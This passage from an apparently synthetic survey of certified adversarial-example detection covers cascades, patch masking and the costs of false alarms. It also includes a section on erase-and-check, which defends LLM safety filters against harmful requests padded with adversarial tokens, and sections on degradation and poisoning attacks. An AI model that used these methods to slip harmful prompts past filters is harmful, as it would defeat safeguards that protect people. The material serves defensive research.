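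They tested the method on four tasks, including malware classification and telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and reported certified radii competitive with those of the best methods, with far less computation. Convexity restricts the shapes the network can learn, but they showed that a convex classifier can still fit the CIFAR-10 cat and dog training images perfectly. This does not establish how well it would do on new images.

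One-class certificates also depend on the attacker's motive. An attacker who wanted to block a competitor's mail would try to make ordinary messages look like spam, and the one-sided check would not detect the attack.

### Certificates that tolerate some confusion

An ordinary certificate treats all label changes the same way. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, argue that some changes hardly matter. For example, if a satellite image shows a highway crossing a river, either "highway" or "river" is a reasonable label. The ordinary check still requires a band of rejected inputs between the two classes, and such images are likely to fall in it.

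One relaxed guarantee lets the system return a set of up to K labels. The same k classes must have the highest scores everywhere within ε of the input, for some k no larger than K. The system flags the input only if no such k exists.

Fixing k in advance would not work. If one class leads clearly and the next two are almost tied, a small change to the input can swap second and third place. The swap changes which labels are in the top two without changing the top label, so a certificate for exactly two labels would flag an input that the ordinary check accepts.

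Leino and Fredrikson build the test into a GloRo network. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for highway, 1.8 for river and 0.9 for forest, and that no class can gain more than 0.5 on another within ε. For k = 1, highway leads river by only 0.2, so the certificate fails. For k = 2, both classes lead forest by at least 0.9, so the set {highway, river} is safe. The relaxed check therefore accepts this image, which the ordinary check flags, and returns both labels.

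The detection proof also holds when sets of labels replace single labels. If the system certifies the set {highway, river} for an altered image, the original also had highway and river as its top two classes. An attacker can change which of them ranks first but cannot add "forest" to the set. An altered highway image with "river" as its top label therefore passes, so the method is suitable only if the user can accept either label.

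An earlier method (Jia et al., 2020) certifies that the true class stays among the top k. As published, it cannot screen live inputs, because nobody knows the true class at run time.

A second variant limits which labels may appear together. The designer lists groups of related classes, and the certified set must lie within one group. CIFAR-100, a set of small images, already has its 100 classes sorted into 20 groups of five. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, Leino and Fredrikson allowed any class to appear with highway and river, and in another test they also allowed two kinds of cropland to appear together.

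They report the benign flag rate directly. The table gives their results, in percentages, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 (36/255). The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it, and covers accepted images whose certified set does not contain the correct label.

| Images | Labels allowed together | Benign flag rate | Accepted, correct label included | Accepted, correct label missing |
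|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | none | 20.4 | 74.9 | 4.7 |
| | any three | 7.3 | 90.8 | 1.9 |
| | highway and river | 17.0 | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| | highway and river, plus the two croplands with each other | 15.1 | 81.9 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 64.0 | 28.1 | 7.9 |
| | any five | 56.2 | 36.0 | 7.8 |
| | related classes | 59.9 | 32.3 | 7.8 |
| TinyImageNet | none | 63.9 | 22.4 | 13.7 |
| | any five | 44.7 | 27.7 | 27.6 |

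The relaxed guarantee suits EuroSAT best. The ordinary network flagged 39% of highway test images, and the network that could return any three labels certified 72% of those. Many of these label sets made sense, such as "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through a field. Allowing confusion only with highway and river, and between the two kinds of cropland, achieved about 40% of the reduction in flags and still ruled out most other combinations.

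The trade-off is less favourable on TinyImageNet. The flag rate fell by 19.2 points, but the share of images accepted with the correct label in the set rose by only 5.3 points. The other 13.9 points are additional accepted images whose certified labels are all wrong. These errors occur without an attacker, and the ordinary network would have sent many more images to the fallback.

Part of the improvement comes from training. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five labels certified a single label for 5% of the images that the ordinary network flagged. It also learned sensible groups of labels. 78% of its certified sets fell within one of the dataset's 20 official groups, although it was trained without being given them.

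### Passing flagged inputs to a second model

If one certified model flags an input, another might certify it. A cascade tries several models in a fixed order and returns the first certified prediction. If no model certifies the input, it returns the last model's prediction without a certificate. This seems to remove nearly all flags on correct answers. For one set of CIFAR-10 models at 2/255, the flagged-but-correct rate was 15.05% for the best single model and appeared to be 0.26% for the cascade.

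Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that the cascade's certificates can be false even if every model has a sound verifier. Their counterexample uses two models and two inputs within ε of each other. At one input, the first model has no certificate and the second certifies a label. At the other input, the first model certifies a different label. The cascade therefore certifies different labels for the two inputs.

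This can happen on the number line with perfect verifiers and ε = 0.5. Model A's boundary is at 0 and model B's is at −0.9. Both label inputs above their boundary "cat" and inputs below it "dog".

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | dog, radius 0.3 | cat, radius 0.6 | accepts "cat" from B |
| −0.6 | dog, radius 0.6 | cat, radius 0.3 | accepts "dog" from A |

An attacker who moves a dog from −0.6 to −0.3 gets the cascade to accept the label "cat". Model A alone would have flagged the altered input, so adding model B made the system less protected against this attack.

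Mangal and colleagues then attacked cascades that Wong, Kolter and two co-authors trained in 2018. The attack searches for a change within the budget that removes the earlier models' certificates and makes a later model give a different label. The table shows some of the results as percentages. "False" is the share of the cascade's correct, certified answers for which the attack found an input within ε that changed the label. The last column is the share of all test images that the cascade still labelled correctly under attack.

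| Images and ε | Best single model, correct and certified | Cascade, supposedly correct and certified | False | Cascade, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 85.27 | 9.65 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 51.95 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 20.58 | 28.32 | 16.00 | 23.79 |
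| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 51.65 | 58.65 | 3.41 | 56.68 |

The attack found false certificates in all 15 cascades. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model, but their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the cascades had the higher accuracy, although a stronger attack might reduce or reverse that difference.

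A screening system might do somewhat better than these figures indicate. The attack also succeeds when no model certifies the altered input and the cascade returns the last model's uncertified answer, but a screening system would flag that input. If the system flags everything that no model certifies, an original that all the models label correctly is safe, because any model that certifies the altered version has a certificate that covers the original and so gives both the same label.

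The danger comes from original images that at least one model misclassifies. The 2018 training method makes these common because it trains each later model only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. A later model may therefore misclassify many images that the first one classifies correctly.

Mangal and colleagues also give a sound voting rule for combining models. The system accepts the label with the most votes only if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other label. Only uncertified models can change their answers within ε, so the winning label would stay ahead even if they all switched to the same rival. With two equally weighted models, this rule can never accept an input that either model flags, because one certified vote does not outnumber one uncertified vote.

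Three models could reduce flags if they succeeded on different but overlapping images. For example, if each model gave correct, certified answers for 50 of 100 images, and exactly two models succeeded on each image that any of them handled, the vote would succeed on 75 images. Real models have not had the right overlap. When Mangal and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 models independently for 2/255, an equal vote gave correct, certified answers for 43.48% of images, compared with 46.43% for the best single model, because the models were too similar. The cascade-trained models overlap too little. An equal vote among them did far worse, and a method that learned the best voting weights usually gave almost all the weight to one model.

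## Certified detection by testing many altered copies of an input

A system can also guarantee detection without a verifier by classifying many copies of the input, each with a different part removed, and flagging the input if the labels disagree. This design suits attacks that can change one part of an input completely but cannot change the rest. The main example is the adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign. The attacker can place a square anywhere in the image and set its pixels to any values. The attack budget is the size of the square, usually given as a percentage of the image's pixels.

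### Why a successful attack causes disagreement

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) illustrates the method with a 30 × 30 pixel image and a 5 × 5 pixel attack patch. The image is divided into nine tiles of 10 × 10 pixels. The patch can touch at most four neighbouring tiles, so a mask that covers a two-by-two block of tiles can always hide it. The mask has four possible positions. The system classifies the full image and the four masked copies, and accepts the image only if all five labels agree.

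To prove that this works, suppose the system accepts an original image with the label "stop", and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks hides the whole patch. With that mask applied, the attacked and original images are identical, so the classifier labels the masked copy "stop", as it did before the attack. If the unmasked attacked image gets any other label, the two labels disagree and the system flags the image.

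The proof works for any classifier and doesn't rely on bounds that could be too loose. But like the half check, it protects only originals that the system would have accepted. Suppose the classifier labels the full original "stop" but labels one masked copy "yield". An attacker can place the patch under that mask and try to change all the other labels to "yield". If this succeeds, all the labels agree and the system accepts the wrong one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tried such attacks on ImageNet with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The attacks succeeded on almost every image that lacked the guarantee. In live use, there is no way to check whether the system would have accepted the original, so Huang and colleagues describe their guarantee as statistical.

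In this section, an unaltered test image is "certified" if the system is guaranteed to flag every successful attack on it. Some patches may still change the image's label.

Tramèr points out that patch size is not a metric, so the link between detection at ε and classification at ε/2 does not carry over to patches. Two small patches in opposite corners can change an image in a way that no single patch of twice the size could. A detector's guarantee against one large patch therefore does not give a classifier that withstands smaller ones. For patches, detection may be much easier than correct classification.

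### Why unaltered images cause disagreement

Every additional copy is another chance of a false alarm. If each of m copies disagrees with the full image on a share p of benign inputs, the benign flag rate lies between p and m·p. It is p if all the copies disagree on the same inputs, and m·p if no two copies disagree on the same input. If the disagreements are independent, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With 20 copies and p = 0.1%, that gives 1.98%, close to the maximum of 2%.

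Neighbouring masks hide much of the same area, so masked copies of an image are not independent, and a real system's flag rate can be far below m·p. The flag rate also depends on what the masks hide. Zhou and colleagues describe a photograph of a combination lock that the classifier labels correctly until a mask hides the dial. The classifier then labels the image "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95, which reasonably describes what remains visible. Another photograph, labelled "flagpole", also shows a church. When a mask hides the flag, the label changes to "church" with a confidence of 0.96.

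Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens with their system, PatchCensor. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into tiles and combines information across them. PatchCensor can hide a tile by making the network ignore it. The table gives results for ImageNet after they fine-tuned the network on images with missing tiles. The numbers of copies come from their formula for a 224 × 224 pixel image, and the other figures are percentages of benign images.

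| Patch size | Masked copies | Benign flag rate | Flagged but correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 169 | 18.12 | 9.03 | 8.21 |
| 2% | 144 | 24.08 | 13.32 | 6.51 |
| 8.2% | 100 | 35.08 | 22.12 | 4.38 |
| 25% | 49 | 51.76 | 36.87 | 2.62 |

A larger patch requires fewer copies because a larger mask has fewer possible positions, but the flag rate still rises because each mask hides more of the image. With a 2% patch, the prediction for the average copy must differ from the prediction for the full image on at least 24.08% ÷ 144 = 0.17% of benign images. With a 25% patch, the minimum is 1.06%.

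Using fewer copies is therefore a poor way to reduce false alarms, because each mask must then be larger for the set to cover every possible patch position. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 36 small masks with four large ones in their system, the time per image fell from 155 to 20 milliseconds, but the rate of false alarms on correctly classified images rose by about 5%.

The flag rate also depends on how much of the image the object fills. At a patch size of 2%, PatchCensor flagged 6.94% of CIFAR-10 images but 28.79% of German traffic signs, although the network labelled 97.09% of the signs correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that signs are harder because they fill most of the picture, so a mask is more likely to hide an important detail. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, some masked copies of a 50 km/h sign read "100 km/h". Without fine-tuning on masked images, PatchCensor flagged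 58.69% of the signs. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results for traffic signs. Its summary table gives a certified share of 83.71% instead of 70.33%, and Zhou and colleagues use the lower figure.)

### Ignoring some of the disagreement

Earlier systems tolerated some disagreement to avoid false alarms. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the masking method for small images. To defend against a 5 × 5 pixel patch, it moves a 7 × 7 pixel mask across the image one pixel at a time, which makes 676 copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so at least nine neighbouring copies, in a 3 × 3 block, hide the patch completely.

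In the simplest version, a block votes for a label only if the classifier assigns that label to all nine of its copies, and the system flags the image if different blocks vote for different labels. A false alarm therefore requires a cluster of misread copies, not just one. For one unaltered digit, the classifier read most copies as "3" but a cluster as "5". An attacker who added a patch to a 5 could have produced the same pattern, so the system flags the digit.

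The full version drops the least confident copy in each block and averages the confidence of the rest. The block votes only if this average reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer votes and fewer false alarms, but an attack can then go undetected if the block that hides the patch does not vote. An image is certified only if every block votes for the correct label.

The next table shows three settings on CIFAR-10 with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. The underlying network labels 92.5% of images correctly. The last column is 92.5% minus the share of images that the system accepts and labels correctly. It is approximate because the system's label may occasionally differ from the network's.

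| Setting | Correct and accepted | Certified | Flagged but correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 78.8% | 77.6% | about 13.7% |
| Middle | 90.6% | 62.1% | about 1.9% |
| Least sensitive | 92.4% | 43.8% | about 0.1% |

The least sensitive setting causes almost no false alarms, but it leaves more than half of all images without a guarantee.

This method was too slow for large photographs because it tested hundreds of copies of each image. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduced the computation by masking the network's intermediate features instead of the pixels. It uses a network in which each feature depends on a region of only 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. It computes the features once, then masks one block at a time and repeats only the final classification step.

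PatchGuard++ flags an image if a masked version has a different label and a confidence above a threshold τ. It certifies an image only if every masked version has the correct label with a confidence above τ. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the system accepted and correctly labelled 62.9% of unaltered images at τ = 0.8 and certified 28.0%. At τ = 0.3, the figures were 56.1% and 45.4%. Lowering the threshold therefore certified another 17.4% of images but also flagged another 6.8% that had correct labels.

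These systems' published accuracies are easy to misread because they treat flagged images differently. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that the papers on Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ leave flagged images out of their accuracy figures. PatchCensor's "clean accuracy" includes them, so its 82.73% on ImageNet at a patch size of 2% is the accuracy of the network alone, while the full system accepts and correctly labels only 69.41% of images.

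### Recovering the label

A false alarm would matter less if the system could also work out the right label. *PatchCleanser* (2021) recovers the label by masking each image twice. Once the first mask hides the patch, the attacker has no influence on what remains, so a second mask anywhere will not change the label if the classifier is robust to missing regions. The system looks for a masked copy whose label stays the same under every second mask, and returns that label. If the original image keeps its label under every pair of masks, the system always returns that label, whatever the patch contains, and never needs to flag the image.

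The paper compares PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, a detection method, on ImageNet, using the same masks and a 2% patch. Minority Reports could certify up to 74.3% of images, but only at a setting with more false alarms. When the two systems had similar accuracy on unaltered images, around 84%, both certified about 60%. An attacker can also force Minority Reports to withhold every answer, whereas PatchCleanser always gives one.

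CrossCert combines label recovery with an alarm. It runs a modified PatchCleanser alongside a system that classifies many small pieces of the image and returns the most common label. A patch can touch only a limited number of pieces. For example, if it can touch at most two of nine, a label that leads by seven votes to two will still win by at least five to four. CrossCert flags the image if the two systems return different labels, or if PatchCleanser finds no masked copy whose label stays the same under every second mask.

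An attack must therefore fool both systems into giving the same wrong label with the same patch. For each system, CrossCert lists the combinations of patch position and wrong label that might work, and it certifies an image if no combination is on both lists. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, it certified 63.15% of images and had a clean accuracy of 81.79%.

CrossCert also gives a stronger guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues call "unwavering". If both systems are certain to recover the same correct label, CrossCert returns that label without a flag, even if the image is attacked. This held for 39.52% of ImageNet images at the same patch size.

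The paper does not report how often CrossCert flags benign images, but its results give an upper bound for those it labels correctly. CrossCert never flags an unaltered image that has the unwavering guarantee, so at most 81.79 − 39.52 = 42.27% of all images can be both correctly labelled and flagged. The true rate may be much lower.

### Protecting images whose copies disagree

HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in December 2025, extends certification to images whose masked copies receive different labels. It still flags all of these images, but it can prove that it would flag their attacked versions too. To do so, it also flags some images whose copies all receive the same label.

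HiCert flags an image if any masked copy has a different label from the full image, or has the same label but a confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies an image if every copy with a wrong label has a confidence below τ, which includes any image with no wrongly labeled copies.

To see why this is sound, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image and the classifier then mislabels the full image. One masked copy hides the patch, so its label and confidence are the same as before the attack. If that copy has the correct label, it disagrees with the full image and HiCert flags the attack. If it has a wrong label, its confidence must be below τ. It then either disagrees with the full image or agrees with it at low confidence, and HiCert flags either case.

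For example, suppose that the classifier labels one masked copy of a "stop" sign "yield" with a confidence of 0.6, and that τ is 0.8. An attacker can put the patch under that copy's mask and make the classifier label every other copy "yield" too. This would defeat PatchCensor, but the mask hides the patch in the first copy, so the confidence there stays at 0.6, below τ, and HiCert flags the image.

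Zhou and colleagues compared several rules on one ImageNet network, using the same 36 masks and a 2% patch. "Full agreement" means that every copy must get the same label as the full image, as in PatchCensor. The PatchGuard++ rows show its rule applied to this network instead of the one Xiang and Mittal used. The "certified" column counts only correctly labelled images, and all figures are percentages of benign images.

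| Rule | Certified | Certified and accepted | Flagged but correct | Benign flag rate | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 17.2 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| Full agreement | 69.3 | 69.3 | 13.2 | 24.1 | 6.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 1.1 |
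| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 68.8 | 86.1 | 0.2 |

The network labels 82.5% of the images correctly, so HiCert at τ = 0.8 certifies nearly all of them. But it also flags almost half of them when they are unaltered. At τ = 1 it would certify and flag every image.

Full agreement gives the most answers that are correct, accepted and protected. PatchGuard++ and HiCert give fewer, and they give the same number at the same threshold, because each both accepts and certifies an image only when all its copies are classified correctly and confidently. They differ on less certain images. At τ = 0.5, PatchGuard++ accepts some correctly labelled images (16.5% of the total) without protection, while HiCert flags them with protection.

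As HiCert's threshold τ rises, each step certifies fewer additional images and adds more false alarms. Moving from full agreement to τ = 0.5 certifies another 8.6% of images and flags another 7.9% that are correctly labelled. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 certifies another 4.1% and wrongly flags another 19.0%. The last step, to 0.9, certifies only another 0.4% and wrongly flags another 28.7%.

HiCert is most useful against an attacker who can choose the original image. Under full agreement, such an attacker can look for an image whose copies already disagree. HiCert leaves fewer such images open to attack, and it also covers some images that the classifier misclassifies without any attack. PatchCensor guarantees only that it will detect a change of label, so an attacker could take a misclassified image that the system would flag, keep its wrong label and add a patch that makes all the copies agree.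 HiCert at τ = 0.8 certifies 67.6% of the misclassified ImageNet images against this attack. Only one of 8,751 misclassified images had copies that all agreed on the correct label.

Covering more kinds of attack also increases false alarms. With τ = 0.8 and a total patch area of 1%, HiCert flagged 47.1% of correctly labelled images when it had to detect a single square patch. The share rose to 55.6% for a rectangle of any shape and 61.2% for two squares.

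Better networks and masks can lower the false-alarm rate without weakening the guarantee. ViP, a 2022 system, applies the full-agreement rule to a transformer that learned to fill in missing parts of images. According to Zhou and colleagues, it certified 74.6% of ImageNet images with a clean accuracy of 83.7%, so about 9.1% of the images were labelled correctly but still flagged. For PatchCensor, the figure was 13.3% at the same patch size.

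### Erasing words from a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) applies the same idea to protecting language models. It considers an attacker who adds text to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it as harmful. The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it, and treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them.

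Suppose an attacker can add up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a request. The system checks the full prompt and copies of it with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d. One of these is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system flags the attacked prompt, whatever the attacker added.

Here, a flag marks a prompt as harmful, whether or not someone has altered it. The system is right to flag an unaltered harmful request, and it can accept a harmless prompt to which someone has added meaningless text. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless prompt. Like the earlier certificates for spam, the guarantee is one-sided, covering only attempts to make harmful prompts look harmless.

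The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter detects. Unlike the rate for image patches, it does not fall as the attack budget grows, because the original request is always among the copies. A larger budget requires more computation and can raise the false-alarm rate but never lower it, because the copies for a budget of 10 tokens are all included in the copies for 20. Shortening a harmless question can make it look dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a" when the last two words are removed.

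The number of copies depends heavily on where the attacker can add text. For a 100-token prompt, guarding against up to 20 tokens added at the end requires 20 shortened copies. If the attacker can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, the number rises to 1,810. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, guarding against up to only three tokens requires 166,750 copies.

If each copy had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the total false-alarm rate would be 1.98% for 20 copies, as calculated earlier, and 84% for 1,810. Real copies of a prompt overlap, so the actual rate could be much lower, and only a test on harmless prompts can measure it.

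The guarantee covers only added text. If an attacker rewords the request or replaces some of its tokens, erasing tokens may not recover the original request, and the proof no longer applies.

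## What false alarms cost in deployment

The share of a certified check's flags that are false alarms depends on how often people attack the system as well as on the benign flag rate. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of which are adversarial examples within the attack budget, and its check flags 5% of the benign ones. The check flags all 100 attacks, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 benign inputs, so attacks make up only about 0.2% of the 50,095 flags.

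Half of the flags would be attacks only if the benign flag rate were 0.01%. Current certified classifiers flag far more benign inputs than that. AD-CERT flagged 0.72% of MNIST digits despite labelling them correctly, and 14.13% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. At the CIFAR-10 rate, at most one flag in about 1,400 would be an attack.

These odds make the flags a lot of work to handle, but they do not by themselves mean that attacks get through. Whoever handles a flagged input has to find the right label and does not need to determine whether someone altered the input. A person can usually label an image correctly, because changes within the usual budgets hardly affect how it looks.

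### When the check pays for itself

Without the check, the 100 attacks succeed. With it, the operator pays for 49,995 false alarms instead. Ignoring the cost of reviewing the attacks themselves, the check pays if

100 × (cost of a successful attack) > 49,995 × (cost of a false alarm).

A successful attack must therefore do about 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. In general, the ratio of the two harms must exceed f(1 − π)/π, where f is the benign flag rate and π is the share of inputs that are attacks. The table gives this minimum ratio for several cases.

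| Attacks per million inputs | 0.1% of benign inputs flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The ratio doubles if the fallback mislabels half of the attacks it receives, because the check then prevents only half of the damage.

π should be the share of inputs that would be attacks without the check. The share among live inputs may differ once the check is running, because attackers may give up on a system they know they cannot fool within the budget. Almost none of the flagged inputs would then be attacks, but removing the check could bring the attackers back.

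Flagging a benign input also has some value when the classifier has misclassified it. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where their predictions are stable. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a fifth of the benign inputs it flags and the fallback corrects them all. The check then prevents about 10,000 ordinary errors per million inputs. If each error costs more than five reviews, the savings exceed the cost of reviewing the flagged benign inputs, even if the check stops no attacks. But a simpler signal than certificates, such as low confidence, might catch ordinary errors just as well.

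### Human review, slower models and refusal

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. Some, such as a simpler model or a set of hand-written rules, keep the system answering but give worse answers. Others, such as human review, protect the quality of the answers but take longer, use more resources or give no answer at all. The average time per input is the model's time plus the share of inputs flagged times the fallback's time. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 5 milliseconds and a reviewer takes 5 seconds, the model handles the million inputs in 83 minutes, and the reviewers need about 70 hours for the flagged ones.

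For the first group, Lorenz and colleagues calculate the quality of the whole system as

(1 − a) · (quality of the model) + a · (quality of the fallback),

where a is the share of inputs flagged. This formula uses average quality, but flags do not fall on inputs at random. Suppose the model labels 95% of benign inputs correctly, the check flags 5%, and a fifth of the flagged inputs are misread. A fallback that is right on 80% of the flagged inputs then leaves overall accuracy at exactly 95%. The formula gives 94.25%, because it treats the flagged inputs as no harder for the model than the rest.

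A fallback model must also resist attack. The certificate covers only the answers the first model gives, so an alteration that triggers a flag and also fools the fallback still succeeds. Mangal and colleagues showed that adding certified models in a cascade can even weaken the system. Using a slower verifier for the same model avoids this problem, because two sound certificates for one classifier can never contradict each other.

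The three kinds of fallback have different costs in different applications.

| Application | Human review | Slower model or verifier | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Delays the message and exposes private mail | Can take minutes | The recipient may never see the message |
| Malware scanner in an app store | Delays the release and needs trained analysts | Can take hours | Blocks a legitimate developer |
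| Traffic signs in a self-driving car | The driver must take over within seconds | Must finish before the car reaches the sign | The car slows down or stops |

A spam message that reaches an inbox takes its reader a few seconds to deal with, about as long as a review. With 100 altered messages per million, a check with a 5% flag rate would therefore take far more time than it saved. But spam is common, and if one message in ten is altered spam, the minimum ratio falls to 0.45. The one-sided check described earlier would lower it further because it does not flag messages already labelled "spam".

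If an analyst needs ten minutes per file, the 49,995 false malware alarms would take about 8,300 hours to review, or more than four years of full-time work. That is 83 hours for each malicious app stopped, which may be worthwhile if each app could reach thousands of phones.

Driving is the hardest case because there is so little time for a fallback. A car that reads 200 signs an hour and flags 5% of them would prompt its driver for help ten times an hour. If it rejected a speed-limit sign, the driver would have to set the speed, unless the car had an up-to-date map of speed limits.

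### Attackers who want a rejection

Some attackers gain from false alarms. They might want to block a competitor's app, disable a car's self-driving mode or exhaust the people who review flags. The certificate does not stop them, because moving an input close enough to a decision boundary makes the check fail even if the label does not change.

Suppose that the verifier is perfect and that an unaltered input lies at distance d from the nearest boundary. An attacker who moves it by ε towards that boundary leaves it at distance d − ε. The system flags the altered input if this distance is less than the check radius r, which happens when d < r + ε. If d is at least r + ε, no change of size ε can trigger a flag, because anything within r of the altered input is within r + ε of the original and so has the same label. For the full check, where r = ε, this threshold is 2ε.

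The next table applies this to the earlier example with normally distributed cats and dogs on a line and an attack budget of 0.5.

| Check radius r | Flagged without an attack | Flagged if the attacker wants it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.73% | 50.00% |
| 0.25 | 6.06% | 30.83% |
| 0.1 | 2.20% | 21.12% |

Reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the benign flag rate by a factor of seven but the forced rate by less than a factor of three.

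In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues argue that every defence that checks whether nearby inputs get the same label is over-cautious, even with a complete verifier. Such a defence flags some altered inputs even though the classifier gives them the same label as every valid input within ε. They also demonstrated attacks that make leading certified defences reject inputs.

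The earlier example with a gap between the classes shows how large the effect can be. Cats are spread evenly between 1 and 2, dogs between −2 and −1, and the boundary is at 0. With ε and r both at 0.9, the system flags no benign input. If an attacker moves a cat from 1.2 to 0.3, the system flags it because the boundary is only 0.3 away. But the nearest dog is 1.3 away, so an attacker could not have moved a dog to 0.3 within the budget, and the label "cat" must be right. The attacker can force such a false alarm on 80% of inputs, all except cats beyond 1.8 and dogs below −1.8. A better verifier would not help, since the boundary is nearby. Avoiding these false alarms would require knowing that no real input lies between the classes, and nobody knows that for photographs.

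A designer can instead train for larger radii. In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, changing an image shrinks its certified radius by at most the size of the change, so an image certified at 72/255 keeps a certificate at 36/255 after any change of up to 36/255. In published results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, LipNeXt trained without generated images correctly labelled and certified 58.8% of images at 72/255. If it runs the full check at 36/255, an attacker limited to changes of that size can therefore raise its flagged-but-correct rate from 11.8% to at most 26.2%. For AOL, an older network trained for large radii, the rate can rise from 7.6% to at most 15.2%. LipNeXt gives correct, certified answers for 9.2 percentage points more images than AOL when there is no attacker, but its guaranteed minimum under attack is only 2.4 points higher.

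These limits apply to attackers who tamper with other people's inputs. Attackers who submit their own have no budget and can send as many borderline inputs as the system will take. Suppose the reviewers can handle 60,000 flags per million inputs, about a fifth more than the usual 50,095. Attackers who supply about 1% of the inputs can fill that spare capacity. The operator must then make benign users wait or accept answers without certificates, and the second option would let attackers disable the check by overloading it. Per-user submission limits make this attack harder, but they also restrict legitimate users who submit a lot.

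### Training data that removes certificates

Lorenz and colleagues studied attackers who plant a backdoor in a network before deployment. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The backdoors in this study made certification fail, so that the system flagged inputs carrying the trigger, whereas most backdoors change the label.

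In one version, the attacker controls the training, as a malicious supplier would. In the other, the attacker only adds mislabelled examples amounting to 1% of the training data. Lorenz and colleagues counted every certified prediction, right or wrong, so each flag rate is 100% minus their figure.

| Images and radius | Training and attack | Untampered network | Tampered network, ordinary images | Tampered network, images with trigger |
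|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | Certified, attacker controls training | 5.2% | 5.9% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.02 | Standard, 1% poisoned data | 12.5% | 13.4% | 84.4% |
| MNIST, 0.02 | Certified, 1% poisoned data | 2.7% | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| MNIST, 0.05 | Certified, 1% poisoned data | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| German traffic signs, 0.005 | Certified, 1% poisoned data | 16.8% | 17.8% | 59.2% |

On ordinary images, the tampered networks look almost the same as the untampered ones, so testing on a normal test set would not reveal the attack. According to the abstract, poisoning 1% of the data lowers the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, however, that drop occurred when the attacker controlled training. Poisoning 1% of the data had its largest effect in a separate test with standard training, where the certified share of triggered images fell from 88.3% to 3.5%.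 Poisoning 0.5% lowered it to 8.9%.

The result in the fourth row may be worse than a large number of flags, because many of the certificates were for wrong labels. That network certified 93.6% of the triggered images, but the five MNIST networks with certified training and poisoned data, each trained for a different radius, labelled only 8.8% of them correctly on average. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that training for large radii had led the network to give arbitrary labels with wide margins. The certificates remained true, since the trigger is a white patch that changes some pixels by much more than 0.05.

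Three existing defences against backdoors did not solve the problem. One removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, but removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images only from 15.6% to 38.0%, still well below the 90.8% for ordinary images. The other two look for signs that a trigger pushes inputs towards one particular label, and they detected nothing because this backdoor has no target label.

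Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just the few flags that a benign test set produces. Human review would then be expensive, since analysts in the malware example would need capacity for a million files instead of 50,095. Lorenz and colleagues also call for proofs that limit how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. The Lipschitz calculation above gives such a limit for changes within a norm budget, but it does not cover triggers.

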